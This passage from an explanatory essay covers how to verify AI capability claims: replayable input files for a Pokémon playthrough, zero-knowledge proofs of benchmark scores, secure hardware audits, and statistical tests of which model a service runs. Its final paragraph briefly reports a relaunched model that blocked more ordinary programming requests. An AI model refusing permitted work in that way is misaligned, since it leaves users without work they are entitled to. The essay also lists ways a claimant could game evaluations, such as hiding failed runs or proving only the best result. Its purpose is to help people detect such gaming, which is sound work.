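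A file of the buttons pressed in each frame of a 25-hour playthrough of *FireRed* would take up about 11 megabytes. The Game Boy Advance has ten buttons, which fit in two bytes, and draws about 60 frames a second, or about 5.4 million in 25 hours. To check the run, an outsider would load the same version of the game in the same emulator, start from a new game, feed in the file and see whether the credits appear. This would rule out edited video, altered game memory and a head start from a saved position.

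A file of recorded button presses would not show whether a model chose them, since a person could have played the game or a program could have searched for a route. A claimant could also hide failures more thoroughly in such a file than in a video. Speedrunners reload a saved position after a mistake and keep only the successful attempt, so the finished file looks like one perfect run. To connect the presses to a model, a claimant would also have to publish the transcript, with each of the model's replies matched to the buttons that followed. Posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every hour during the run would make the log hard to rewrite later, though the claimant could still abandon a bad run and start another.

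The tools for doing this with AI players already exist. OpenAI's Gym Retro, a 2018 toolkit for training AI on old console games, can save an agent's play as a starting state and a list of button presses, and ARC Prize publishes replays of its puzzle games. But none of the well-known Pokémon runs by language models appears to have come with a file that replays the whole game. Hu's public log comes closest, but it would be enough only if it specified the exact frame of each press, because timing affects random events such as which creatures appear. If Anthropic recorded the inputs from Fable 5's playthrough, it could release such a file without revealing anything about the model or the harness.

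### Proving a score while keeping the model secret

A benchmark score is harder to check because it depends on weights that the developer wants to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof can help with this. It lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test scores. (A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) It would work roughly as follows:

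1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, a short code calculated from the weights. It doesn't reveal them, but changing even one weight would produce a different code.
2. Software converts the model's calculations into a long list of additions and multiplications, which is the form that the proof system can handle. This usually means rounding the weights.
3. The developer runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer.
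4. Anyone can check the proofs and mark the answers.
5. When the model goes on sale, a customer can ask for a proof that an ordinary answer came from weights with the same commitment.

The last step would have quickly settled the arguments over o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, because the tested and released versions would have had different commitments.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on models far smaller than a modern chatbot. In the same year, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* reported a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights that took under 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 500 short answers would take about five days on one machine. Proving Hu's 2,000 turns of *FireRed* would take about three weeks, even if each turn needed only one proof and Fable 5 had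 no more than 13 billion weights. Developers could reduce the computing by proving only a random sample of answers that someone else picks after the run.

The proof also covers only the model's own calculations. A developer could run the test fifty times and prove only the best result, unless it had fixed the random choices in advance. The proof would still be valid if the model had memorised the answers. On an agentic test, much of the work happens in the harness and tools, which the proof doesn't cover.

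### Secure hardware

A cheaper option is to rely on a special chip. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one for testing models in *Attestable Audits*, with a prototype that ran Llama 3.1. In such an audit:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the test program, and each inspects its code.
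2. The chip starts the program in the sealed area and signs a fingerprint of it, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score, signed together with fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code.
5. Readers check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

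Neither side sees the other's secrets, which would have met ARC Prize's objection to testing Fable 5. The method is also fast enough for large models. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips for most typical requests to a language model.

The weakness is that readers must trust the chip. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could record its memory traffic with inexpensive equipment and extract its signing keys. Anyone with such a key could sign a score for a test that never took place. This is a particular problem for AI audits, because the developer being audited often owns the server or rents it from a close partner. Running the audit in a data centre that neither side controls would make this attack much harder.

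### Testing which model a service runs

Customers don't have to wait for proofs or special chips to check whether an online service runs the model it names. They can send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy, and compare how often each gives particular answers. Suppose the trusted copy begins its reply with "Sure" in 120 of 200 samples, and the service does so in 90 of 200. The rates are 60% and 45%, and the standard error of the difference is

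√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05.

The gap is three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the two were the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more sensitive version in *Model Equality Testing*, which compares whole replies. They tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights.

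A difference in the answers doesn't prove fraud, because companies often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and a different default setting would also change the answers. Nor do matching answers prove that the model is the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text can miss small changes, or a service that swaps the model for only some requests.

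An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model, but can save a set of its answers on launch day and compare them with later ones. This can show whether the product has changed since launch, but not whether the launch version produced the published scores. A tester who had saved Fable 5's answers to ordinary programming requests in June 2026 could have noticed in July, before paying for another full benchmark run, that the relaunched model blocked more of those requests.
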